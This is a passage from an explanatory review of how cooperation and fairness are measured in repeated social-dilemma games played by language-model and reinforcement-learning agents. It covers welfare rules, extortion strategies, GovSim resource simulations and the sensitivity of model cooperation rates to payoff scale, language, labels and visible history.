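Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the experiment with four newer models and ran each condition 500 times. In balanced populations, aggressive players took over in only 2 to 27 per cent of runs. Cooperative players won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt style, and neutral players in the other two. The difference between cooperative and neutral winners matters little, because the two strategies behave almost alike in most combinations.

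The table gives the percentage of runs in which aggressive players took over after starting with eight of the 12 places. The "scenario" prompt disguised the game as a real situation such as a trade negotiation, and the "self-revision" prompt asked the model to criticise and rewrite its strategy.

| Model | Direct prompt | Scenario | Self-revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 32 | 59 |
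| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 | 65 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | 60 | 62 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22 | 46 | 28 |

All 12 figures are below the 67 per cent that chance would give, so aggression was at a disadvantage even when most agents were aggressive. When each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed, the disadvantage mostly disappeared and the figures rose to between 52 and 77 per cent. Three combinations then exceeded 67 per cent, all from Google models, although the paper counts only two.

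Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the provider is the strongest correlate of the outcome, but judging by the table, the prompt seems to matter at least as much. Averaged over the models, aggressive takeovers rise from 24 per cent with the direct prompt to 51 per cent with either of the other prompts, while the averages for the three companies range from 32 to 51 per cent. Google's two models differ significantly in balanced populations with the direct prompt, at 2 and 14 per cent. The 500 runs all reuse the same 25 strategies per attitude, so we can't tell from them how much a fresh set from the same model would change the result.

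#### Larger and mixed populations

Each population in these two studies contained strategies from only one model. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), which studied a game about donating to others, has the same limitation and points out that mixed populations are far more likely in practice.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested mixtures of strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote 512 "collective" and 512 "selfish" strategies for each of three group games. The games were a public goods game, one in which at least half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster, and one about harvesting a shared resource. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, not who they were.

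In the simulation, 512 users then played in groups of 4 or 64. After four games, each user compared payoffs with another user chosen at random and copied that user's model and attitude with a probability that increased with the difference in payoff. With groups of 64, the population moved towards selfish strategies and low total payoffs.

This seems to conflict with the advantage of cooperation in populations of 12, and Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that population size or the selection method may explain the difference. The difference may also come from the games themselves, because defecting in return keeps aggressive strategies from earning much in a two-player match, but in an anonymous group it also hurts the cooperators.

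In the public goods game, the incentive to defect also grows with the group. The multiplier stays at 2, so a player who contributes a point gets back half a point in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. A larger group therefore means both more opponents and a stronger incentive to defect. Raising the multiplier in proportion to the group size would keep each contributor's return the same and separate the two effects.

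## How gains are shared and how long they last

Alternation and Exploitation have the same group mean payoff, 2.5 points a round. In Alternation both players average 2.5, but in Exploitation B averages 5 and A gets nothing. Which match went better for the pair depends on the rule a researcher chooses for combining the two payoffs.

### Sum, minimum and product

The table applies three rules to the players' total payoffs. The utilitarian rule adds them. The maximin rule, often associated with the philosopher John Rawls, uses only the lowest. Nash welfare multiplies the totals together.

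| Record | Totals for A and B | Sum | Lowest payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation | 25 and 25 | 50 | 25 | 625 |
| Collapse | 20 and 20 | 40 | 20 | 400 |
| Recovery | 20 and 20 | 40 | 20 | 400 |
| Exploitation | 0 and 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

By the sum, Exploitation ties with Alternation for first place. By either of the other rules, it comes last.

Each rule has a drawback. The sum is the same however the points are split. The minimum counts only the worst-off player's total, so totals of 20 and 20 score the same as 20 and 1,000. The product rises when either player gains and, for a given sum, is highest when the players share equally. But it depends on where the payoff scale starts. If we add 5 points to every payoff, the totals become 50 and 100 in Exploitation and 70 and 70 in Collapse. The products are then 5,000 and 4,900, so Exploitation moves ahead of Collapse, although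 the players' incentives haven't changed. The sum and the minimum don't have this problem, but using them assumes that a point is worth the same to both players.

A single formula contains all three rules. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, use it to train agents that care about fairness. For two players with payoffs a and b and equal weights, it is

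W = ((a^ρ + b^ρ)/2)^(1/ρ).

At ρ = 1 this is the ordinary average, which ranks outcomes as the sum does. As ρ approaches 0 it approaches the square root of the product, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lower payoff. Applied to payoffs per round, the formula always gives Collapse a score of 2. Exploitation scores 2.5 at ρ = 1, 1.25 at ρ = 0.5 and 0 in the limit at ρ = 0. The two matches tie at a ρ of about 0.76, so anyone who uses this formula and prefers Collapse to Exploitation is choosing a lower ρ than that. (Wei and colleagues write that an agent with ρ = 0 ignores inequality, but in their formula that is true at ρ = 1.)

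### The equality index

Many studies report the total and the distribution separately. The usual measure of distribution is the equality index, which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient:

E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |R(i) − R(j)| / (2N × Σᵢ R(i)),

where R(i) is player i's total payoff, N is the number of players, and the double sum counts every pair of players in both orders. For two players, it simplifies to

E = 1 − |R(1) − R(2)| / (2 × (R(1) + R(2))).

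Alternation, Collapse and Recovery all score 1. Exploitation scores 1 − 50/100 = 0.5, although one player has everything. With no negative payoffs, the lowest possible score is 1/N, or 0.5 for two players and 0.2 for five. Wei and colleagues avoid this by replacing N with N − 1 in the formula, which gives Exploitation a score of 0. Published papers call both versions "equality", so readers have to check the formula before comparing scores from different papers.

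Negative payoffs cause worse problems for the index. With payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which Han and colleagues used in their model of punishment and reward, a player exploited for ten rounds ends with −10 points and the exploiter with 20. The index is then 1 − 30/20 = −0.5. Adding 1 point to every payoff raises the index to 0.5. The index is undefined when the players' totals sum to zero, and it can exceed 1 when the sum is negative. For example, totals of −30 and −10 give an index of 1.25.

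Even when it works as intended, the index does not measure how many points the players earn in total. Two players who defect in all ten rounds get 10 points each, and two who always cooperate get 30 each, but both pairs score 1.

The result also depends on when the match stops. Alternation gives A and B equal totals after ten rounds, but after nine rounds A has 20 points and B has 25, for a score of 0.94. After one round the score is 0.5. Short matches with random endings will therefore make alternation look less fair than it would over a longer period.

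### Extortion

Exploitation is easy to spot when one player never cooperates, but Press and Dyson (2012) found a subtler way to take an unequal share. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* shows that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the other player does. In the extortionate version, the player's gain over mutual defection is always a multiple of the partner's gain, and the player chooses the multiple.

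Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a player's gain is its payoff minus the 1 it would get from mutual defection. The extortioner wants three times its partner's gain. After each round, it subtracts three times its partner's gain from its own, divides the result by 26, and adds 1 if it cooperated in that round. The total is its chance of cooperating in the next round. Other divisors also work, as long as every chance stays between 0 and 1. In the table, the extortioner's move comes first.

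| Last round | Own gain minus three times the partner's | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 85% |
| CD | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 50% |
| DC | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 27% |
| DD | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0% |

Over a long match, the extortioner's cooperation rate can't keep rising or falling, so these adjustments must average zero. The quantity in the middle column must then average zero too, which means the extortioner's average gain is exactly three times its partner's.

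The partner can still affect how much both of them earn:

| Partner's behaviour | Extortioner earns | Partner earns | Cooperation rate | Group mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 | 82% | 2.82 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 | 40% | 2.04 |
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 |

In the first row, the partner earns barely half as much as the extortioner, and over a third less than it would under full cooperation. Most summaries would hide this. The cooperation rate is 82 per cent, because the partner cooperates in every round and the extortioner in 7 of every 11. The group mean payoff is 2.82, close to the 3.00 of full cooperation, and the equality index is also high, at 0.84. Publishing each player's payoff would make the gap obvious.

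The partner has a reason to accept extortion, because cooperating fully earns it 1.91 and always defecting earns it only 1. Press and Dyson argue that a partner who adjusts its play only to raise its own score will end up cooperating fully. Their numerical experiments support this, but they have no general proof. For a partner who suspects that the extortioner might back down, the match instead resembles an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Remembering more of the match doesn't help the partner escape extortion.

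Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family of strategies, with a multiple of 1, so it makes the two players' long-run payoffs equal. As the multiple grows, the most an extortioner can earn rises towards 4.33, but the partner's best payoff falls towards 1, which gives the partner less reason to cooperate.

### Resistance to extortion

Extortioners do badly against each other because they never cooperate after mutual defection. Once two of them both defect in the same round, they are stuck at 1 point each per round. This limits how far extortion can spread in a population. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) also cites earlier theoretical work in which extortioners did not come to dominate.

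A partner can also commit to a strategy that makes extortion unprofitable. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, call such strategies "unbending". One kind is a "generous" relative of the extortion strategy, which takes on the larger part of any loss. Suppose the partner's strategy keeps its own shortfall from 3 points at twice the extortioner's. Each player then enforces one equation, and the two equations together determine both payoffs. The extortioner earns 2.33 if it demands twice its partner's gain, 2.20 if it demands three times the gain, and 3 if it demands equal gains. The partner earns even less than the extortioner in the first two cases, 1.67 and 1.40, so the strategy benefits the partner only if the extortioner responds to its own losses.

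Chen and Fu also count win-stay, lose-shift as unbending, but this depends on the payoffs. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, an extortioner that demands three times its partner's gain earns 2.36 against win-stay, lose-shift. Larger demands raise its payoff slightly, to a limit of about 2.67. A fair player who opens with cooperation earns 3, so extortion still earns less than fairness. Larger demands lower the extortioner's payoff only if T + S is less than 2P. In such games, as Chen and Fu point out, an extortioner can even end up with less than its partner.

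The evidence from people is mixed. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019) summarises earlier experiments in which people played against extortionate computer programs. The players gave in for a while, then defected to punish the program, giving up some of their own earnings to do so. In the paper's own experiment, pairs of students played 49 rounds. Some pairs played only for their ordinary earnings. In other pairs, one player could win a €10 bonus for finishing at least 10 per cent ahead of the partner. In the rest, both players could compete for the bonus.

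| | No bonus | Bonus for one player | Bonus open to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Rounds of mutual defection | 24% | 46% | 45% |
| Earnings per round, without bonus | €0.23 | €0.19 | €0.19 |

In games without a bonus, Becks and Milinski identified nine players whose results fitted a generous strategy and found no sign of extortion among the rest.

In this experiment, some players' results did resemble extortion, mainly when a bonus was available for being ahead. With the bonus available, these players did not become more cooperative as the match went on. Their partners sometimes defected in return, so they earned significantly less than the generous players, not counting the bonus. The bonus was larger than the roughly €9 that an average player earned in the whole match, so it more than made up for the loss.

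*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) reports that an extortionate program earned more than a generous one when matches were long and people knew they were playing against a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs eventually averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. This is probably because punishing a fixed program can't change its behaviour, so people who know this have less reason to lower their own payoff to punish it.

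### Early and late gains

The sum, minimum and product all give Collapse and Recovery the same score, because they ignore when the players earned their points. Economists usually take time into account by discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, a point is worth 0.9 points if it arrives one round later, 0.81 if it arrives two rounds later, and so on. A player's discounted total is

Σ 0.9^(t − 1) × (payoff in round t).

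Each player's discounted total is 14.7 in Collapse and 11.3 in Recovery. Collapse scores higher because the good rounds come first. Discounting also makes Alternation slightly unequal, at 15.4 for A and 17.1 for B, because B is the first to earn 5.

Yet most people would rather be in Recovery after round 10, when both of its players are cooperating. If each pair kept playing as it did in round 10, Recovery would overtake Collapse within seven more rounds, even with discounting. Over an endless match, the totals would be 21.8 for Recovery and 18.2 for Collapse. A discounted total for ten rounds leaves out everything after round 10, which is reasonable if the relationship really stops there but misleading if the researcher only stopped recording.

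If each round of a match has a 90 per cent chance of leading to another, fewer matches reach the later rounds, so those rounds already count for less in an average of total payoffs over many matches. Applying a discount factor of 0.9 to account for random endings would double-count the risk that a match ends.

### Four measures for a shared resource

Timing matters even more when agents' current choices determine what is left for later. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues studied this in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), using agents that learn by trial and error to collect apples. As in Commons Harvest, apples don't grow back in an area that the agents have stripped bare. An agent can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 time steps.

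Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can adequately track a group whose members have partly conflicting interests. They use four:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | All agents' rewards added together, divided by the number of time steps |
| Equality | The equality index, with N in the formula |
| Sustainability | The average time step at which agents collect rewards |
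| Peace | The average number of agents in play, not in a time-out |

Separate measures proved useful during training. At first the agents moved at random, and apples were plentiful. After about 900 practice games, they harvested so well that they stripped the map early in each game. Efficiency fell to less than half its starting level, and sustainability dropped sharply. Both recovered from about game 1,500 and eventually slightly exceeded their starting levels.

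The agents' efficiency improved because they learned to shoot each other with a beam that put the target in a time-out. With some agents always in a time-out, fewer were harvesting at once and the apples could grow back. Peace declined steadily over the same period, which efficiency does not measure. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents' final behaviour was much less sustainable.

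Measuring equality added information because total reward could be high even when one agent guarded a territory and kept the others out. On maps with walled regions that had a single entrance, an agent could do this, and rewards became more unequal. On one such map, the first agent to learn to do so kept its advantage for the rest of training.

The sustainability measure doesn't work well for the prisoner's dilemma. It averages the times at which a player's reward is above zero, regardless of the reward's size. In Collapse and Recovery, every payoff is 3 or 1, so all ten rounds count equally and both matches score 5.5. Weighting each round by its payoff would give 4.25 for Collapse and 6.75 for Recovery. Subtracting 1 point from every payoff would also separate them, with scores of 3 and 8, because mutual defection would then earn 0. The original measure suits the apple game better, since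 an agent there either collects an apple or doesn't.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) also reported collective reward, equality and sustainability separately in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. They gave agents one penalty for earning less than others and another for earning more. In a harvesting game like the one above, one agent out of five with the penalty for earning less was enough to improve the group's results, because it punished agents that took too much. Judging the outcome by the original rewards is especially important here, because an agent's payoff after penalties also reflects how unequal the rewards were.

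### Language models and a shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar set of measures to language models in a simulation called GovSim. Five copies of a model shared a lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately chose how much to catch and then discussed the results. The remaining fish doubled, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons were left, the fish population collapsed. The group could therefore catch 50 tons a month, or 10 tons per agent, indefinitely. Two other scenarios used the same arithmetic for a pasture and a polluted river.

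Like Perolat's team, Piatti and colleagues use several measures rather than a single score. They report how many months the resource lasted, the share of runs that reached the full 12 months, the average gain per agent, efficiency, the equality index and over-usage. Efficiency is the total catch divided by the 600 tons that a careful group could take in a year. The table shows some of their results, for models that are now several generations old.

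| Model | Runs lasting 12 months | Average months | Efficiency | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 1.0 | 17% | 57% |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 0% | 1.0 | 17% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 26% | 91% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 49% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 55% | 94% |

Claude-3 Haiku's agents show the equal-poverty problem in real data. They used up the resource in the first month of every run, but shared it almost as equally as GPT-4o's agents, which had the best results of the 15 models. Their efficiency of 17 per cent also overstates how well they did, since emptying the lake in one month yields 100 of the 600 tons.

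Over-usage is harder to interpret. The printed formula defines it as the share of choices in which one agent takes more than the whole group's sustainable catch. If five agents each took 20 tons from a 100-ton lake, they would empty it and over-usage would still be zero. The paper reports 36 per cent for Claude-3 Haiku, but the formula allows at most 20 per cent, because only one of the five agents can catch more than 50 of the 100 tons. The software probably used a lower limit, such as each agent's share, or counted what agents asked for instead of what they got.

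In another test, a selfish newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months. The share of runs lasting 12 months fell from 53 to 33 per cent, efficiency from 55 to 31 per cent, and equality from 94 to 72 per cent. The equality measure was informative here because the damage came from one agent taking more than the rest.

#### Later versions

Later studies that use GovSim differ in how many of its measures they report. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reports all six. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports five but also combines them in a weighted score that favours survival and low over-usage, which brings back the single number that Piatti and colleagues had avoided. *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses only survival and total gain, so a run in which one agent took nearly everything could score as well as an equal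 one. Leaving out equality would matter a great deal in the game used in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), where one agent has the right to take everything left in the pool.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models in a harsher version of the fishing game. Each of the five agents needs seven units of fish a round and drops out for good if its catch and savings can't cover that. In some conditions, the agents can also write laws and vote on them, including laws that expel members. A run succeeds if it lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves.

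When the lake could feed everyone, 52.5 per cent of runs succeeded without laws and 75 per cent with them. The difference is no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. These rates can't be compared with those from 2024 because of the added need for food.

In the harshest setting, the lake shrinks until it can sustain a catch of only 28 units a round, while five agents need 35. The table gives results from 40 runs per condition for groups that could pass laws.

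| Condition | Successful runs | Average survivors | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.5% | 0.45 | 8.7% |
| Majority vote, with extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.82 | 17.4% |
| Majority vote, with a reserve of 100 units | 27.5% | 1.40 | 9.3% |

Extended reasoning and a reserve each succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. But all 11 successes with extended reasoning involved expelling members, while ten of the 11 with a reserve kept all five agents in the group. The success rate doesn't distinguish these outcomes because an expelled agent doesn't count as having starved. The average number of survivors and the Gini coefficient both reflect the difference, and Rehm reports expulsions separately for this reason.

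### Sharing the work

Two players can also receive equal payoffs while one of them does all the work, so Wei and colleagues, in the manuscript with the fairness formula, measured work as well as rewards. (The manuscript has a 2022 conference header but appeared in July 2026.) Two learning agents played Clean Up, the river-cleaning game. The "contribution" score is the total number of cleaning actions by both agents per time step. The "mutual" score applies the equality formula, using N − 1, to cleaning instead of payoffs, so it is 0 when one agent does all the cleaning and 1 when both clean equally.

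| Agents trained to maximise | Reward per time step | Contribution | Mutual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pair's average reward | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| A mix of altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.74 |

The two pairs did almost the same amount of cleaning, so a measure of total effort would rate them about equally cooperative. But in the first pair, one agent did all the cleaning while the other picked apples. In the second, both agents usually cleaned, and the pair collected about 70 per cent more reward. Each average comes from ten training runs in a version of the game where half of all attempts to clean failed.

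An uneven division of work can be fair and efficient. One agent might specialise in cleaning and receive half of the apples in return, which would give a mutual score of 0 and an equality index of 1. If the cleaner received nothing, both scores would be 0 by Wei and colleagues' formulas. The mutual score is therefore most useful alongside the equality index, since neither on its own shows whether the agents who did the work also benefited.

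## How stable the measures are for language models

Measuring a language model's cooperation rate involves many choices that have nothing to do with the model, such as the size of the payoffs, the language of the prompt, the names of the actions, the number of past rounds shown and what the prompt says about goals. Some choices can turn a model that nearly always cooperates into one that rarely does, while others hardly matter. For example, Tewolde and colleagues found that the continuation probability made little difference when the same partners kept meeting.

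### The common prompt format

Later studies have largely kept the format of *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, the 2023 paper that found GPT-4 unforgiving. In each round, software describes the payoffs in words, gives the history of the match and asks both models for a move. In the 2023 study, matches lasted ten rounds, and the researchers named the actions F and J to avoid hinting at an answer. They asked for a single token (a short piece of text) at temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness from the output.

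GPT-4 stayed unforgiving when researchers reordered the options, labelled them with numbers or other letters, or called the payoffs points, dollars or coins. Extra information had more effect. For example, a warning about mistakes made GPT-4 more forgiving. In a coordination game, GPT-4 failed to follow a partner who alternated between the two options, but did better if it first had to predict the partner's move.

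The 2023 checks, which included changes to the payoffs, focused on one model that is now several generations old. Since then, matches have grown to as many as 500 rounds, and many researchers let models reason before they answer. They also tend to use temperatures of 0.7 or 1, so the same prompt can lead to different matches.

### Payoff scale

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes the units but not the incentives, so theory predicts no effect on behaviour if the payoffs measure what the players care about. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *More at Stake* with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which models try to keep their penalties low. A lone defector gets a penalty of 0, mutual cooperators get 2 each, mutual defectors 6 each and a lone cooperator 10.

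In the first version, from January 2026, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played 1,800 matches in English, French, Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese, with the penalties multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. Defection was more common at the smallest scale, but the link between scale and strategy was weak, at 0.065 on a measure from 0 to 1. The reported tests imply about 3,830 records of play, but the design could produce only 3,600.

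The researchers have since rewritten the paper around new data from August and September 2026. Six newer models played copies of themselves in the same five languages at ten scales, from 0.01 to 1,000, for 12,000 matches in total. The table gives cooperation rates in per cent. In the last column, a set-up is one scale in one language, and each model played 40 matches per set-up.

| Model | Average | Lowest and highest scale average | Lowest and highest of 50 set-ups |
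|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 37 and 45 | 17 and 69 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 61 | 44 and 68 | 24 and 90 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 75 | 68 and 87 | 53 and 94 |
| Qwen3 235B | 44 | 40 and 49 | 33 and 55 |
| Grok 4.20 | 71 | 27 and 91 | 12 and 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62 | 58 and 65 | 47 and 74 |

The six models' ranking by cooperation depended on the scale. Grok was the least cooperative at a scale of 0.01 and the most cooperative at a scale of 2. Its cooperation rate was 88 per cent at a scale of 10, fell to 65 per cent at 100 and rose to 87 per cent at 1,000.

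Huynh and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation between set-ups each factor accounts for. They left Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite out of this analysis because its provider marks it as a preview. The model accounts for 45 per cent. Scale and language alone account for only 6 and 2 per cent, but differences in how models react to them account for another 18 and 17 per cent. A rate from this game therefore reflects both the model's general behaviour and its response to the particular set-up, in roughly comparable amounts.

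Averaging over models hides much of this variation because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. For example, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated more as the numbers grew, while Qwen3 cooperated less. The five models' individual cooperation rates varied by an average of 25 points across scales, but their combined rate varied by only 15.

Grok's cooperation rate already varied by 76 points across scales in round 1, before the players had any history. It is still unclear why the numbers matter. Small decimals might be unusual inputs for a model, or large penalties might outweigh the rest of the prompt. In a small test with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, writing the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by about 1 point, while raising the scale from 0.1 to 1 changed it by about 10, so number formatting probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The effect also doesn't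 look like the human response to higher stakes, which in experiments is usually modest and appears when the sums are large relative to people's income.

### Language and wording

At the original scale, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 26 per cent of the time in Vietnamese and 69 per cent in Chinese. GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated 86 per cent of the time in English and 47 per cent in Arabic. The January version interpreted gaps like these as cultural and called the effect "linguistic-cultural priming". It found that Arabic and Chinese prompts both led models towards unconditional strategies.

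The rewritten version reports a flaw in the prompts for those two languages. The Arabic and Chinese prompts list penalties but tell the model to maximise its reward. A model that took this literally would cooperate, because cooperating gives the larger number whatever the other player does (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0). The January study used the same framework, so its finding may also reflect the wording, although it reports that native speakers checked the prompts. Comparisons between scales within one language are safer because the wording stays the same.

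### Instructions and labels

Each prompt also told the agent, in one sentence, that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. The table shows how many percentage points more often agents cooperated when told they were cooperative.

| Model | Scale 0.1 | Scale 1 | Scale 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −23 | +18 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −10 | −5 | +10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −58 | +24 | +23 |
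| Qwen3 235B | −92 | −70 | −57 |
| Grok 4.20 | −43 | −32 | −23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +60 | +69 | +69 |

Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite responded as expected at every scale. Qwen3 did the opposite throughout, cooperating 7 per cent of the time when told it was cooperative and 80 per cent when told it was selfish. Huynh and colleagues suspect that the story in the prompt is ambiguous, since a "cooperative" prisoner might cooperate with the police. Qwen3's average of 44 per cent is far from both rates, and its rate looks steady in the earlier table only because every set-up there mixes the two instructions.

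The action labels are another possible source of error. "Option A" always meant defection, so the researchers can't tell a preference for defection from a preference for the letter A. A model that ignored the payoffs and chose A 70 per cent of the time would have a cooperation rate of 30 per cent. If the researchers swapped the labels, the same model's rate would be 70 per cent. Swapping them in half of the matches would reveal the problem.

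The software recorded a defection after three failed attempts to read a reply, so even the treatment of unusable replies affects the cooperation rate. The software never had to apply this rule to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. For the other models, the only check was whether unusable replies exceeded 2 per cent of a run.

### Does a changed rate mean a changed strategy?

A cooperation rate can change because players adopt a new strategy or because they keep the same strategy but their partners behave differently. A tit-for-tat player, for example, cooperates more with a more cooperative partner. To look for changes in strategy, Huynh and colleagues compared each agent's ten moves with four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift.

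In January they trained a neural network on 10,000 artificial matches played by these rules, some with random errors, and used it to label the models' play. They kept only the labels with a confidence above 0.9, which were roughly 90 per cent of the total. Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift together made up 45 per cent of the labels.

The rewritten version is more careful:

1. Software works out what each rule would have prescribed after every round of the actual match.
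2. If exactly one rule fits all ten moves, the agent gets that label.
3. If several rules fit, as they do when both players always cooperate, the network chooses among them.
4. If no rule fits, the network chooses the one that the moves most resemble.

Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift now account for only 22 per cent of the labels, but both the models and the method changed, so we can't tell which caused the drop. In about 95 per cent or more of these cases, no rule fitted exactly. The network is also less reliable on irregular play. It correctly identified 98 per cent of artificial players in matches like those it had trained on, but 81 per cent when a fifth of the moves were errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano depart from the nearest rule in about a fifth of their moves. As the researchers stress, the labels therefore show only which rule a model's play most resembles, and a model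 labelled "tit-for-tat" may not be following that rule.

The study doesn't calculate how much of each change in the cooperation rate comes from a change of strategy, but its label shares give a rough idea for Grok. Between scales of 0.01 and 2, Grok's cooperation rate rose by 64 percentage points. The share of agents labelled "always cooperate" rose from 18 to 82 per cent and the share labelled "always defect" fell from 67 to 4 per cent, while the other two shares hardly changed. Almost all of the rise therefore looks like a switch from near-constant defection to near-constant cooperation. But the labels and the rate are calculated from the same moves, so the labels aren't independent evidence that Grok changed its strategy.

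Claude Haiku 4.5 shows the reverse problem. Its cooperation rate barely changed, from 41 per cent at the smallest scale to 40 per cent at the largest, but the share of agents whose play fitted exactly one rule fell from 20 to 3.5 per cent. The effect of the instruction to be cooperative also reversed, from lowering cooperation by 21 points to raising it by 21.

Huynh and colleagues also conclude that the models' moves depended more on their own last move than on their partner's. On a scale where 1 means that a player always repeats its last move, Qwen3 scored 0.75. Some of that score probably comes from combining data from the two instructions. An agent that ignored the history and cooperated 7 or 80 per cent of the time, depending on its instruction, would still score about 0.54 in the combined data, because its last move is a good clue to which instruction it received. Separate scores for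 each instruction would show how large this effect is.

### Visible history

*The Memory Curse* varied how many past rounds the models could see, from 0 to 80. Seven open models played copies of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and the simultaneous trust game. The prompt instructed them to aim for long-term rewards and to reason before each move, and gave the chance of another round as about 99 per cent. The table shows some of the cooperation rates, in per cent.

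| Game and model | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47 | 99 | 92 | 23 | 21 |
| Public goods, GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | 73 | 75 | 23 | 4 |
| Public goods, Gemma-3-12B | 8 | 0 | 74 | 75 | 53 |
| Public goods, Llama-3.3-70B | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Traveler's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 26 | 98 | 89 | 35 | 8 |
| Trust game, Mistral-7B | 15 | 22 | 38 | 39 | 35 |

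Most models cooperated little without any history, much more when they could see one or two past rounds, and less again as the history grew. The paper calls this decline the "memory curse" and finds it in 18 of the 28 model-game pairings. The size of the decline varied widely. When the visible history grew from two rounds to 80, cooperation fell by 81 points for Qwen2.5-Coder in the traveler's dilemma but by only 3 points for Mistral in the trust game. In the public goods game, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma cooperated at almost the same rate with two rounds visible but were 49 points apart with 80.

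The paper counts ten exceptions, in which cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or more. Its table of rates supports only nine, even if we ignore histories shorter than two rounds. Five are in the prisoner's dilemma: Gemma, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen2.5-Coder. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder are also exceptions in the public goods game, and both Llama models are exceptions in the traveler's dilemma. No model was an exception in all four games. Llama-3.3-70B came closest, but its cooperation in the trust game fell from 100 per cent with one round in view to 33 per cent with ten.

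#### What the tests of the cause support

The researchers tested why a longer history reduces cooperation. In their cleanest test, they replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in the trust game with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, although the prompt was as long as before, so the length of the text alone can't explain the decline. But any player who reciprocates would cooperate more after reading that its partner had nearly always cooperated, so the test doesn't show that the models are unusually sensitive to old defections.

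Another test paired an agent that saw two rounds of history with one that saw 80. In the trust game, the agent with the longer history cooperated less than its partner. For Llama-4-Scout, the gap was 28 points. This is good evidence that the longer history itself makes a difference, since the two agents were copies of one model and shared the same record of play.

The researchers also counted words in the models' reasoning. When the models could see 80 rounds, they used more language about the future in the exceptional pairings than in those where cooperation had declined. To test whether such reasoning causes cooperation, the researchers trained Mistral-7B further on examples of it from the public goods game. When the model could see 80 rounds, its cooperation rate rose from 50 to 100 per cent in that game and from 35 to 100 per cent in the trust game, which the training hadn't covered.

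This result is less conclusive than it looks, because 98 per cent of the training examples ended in a cooperative move, and Mistral may have learned to cooperate whatever happens. Its cooperation rate in the trust game also rose from 38 to 92 per cent with only two rounds in view, so the training raised cooperation in general, not only when the history was long. It would help to train a second copy on cooperative examples that don't mention the future, and to have the trained model play against a persistent defector.

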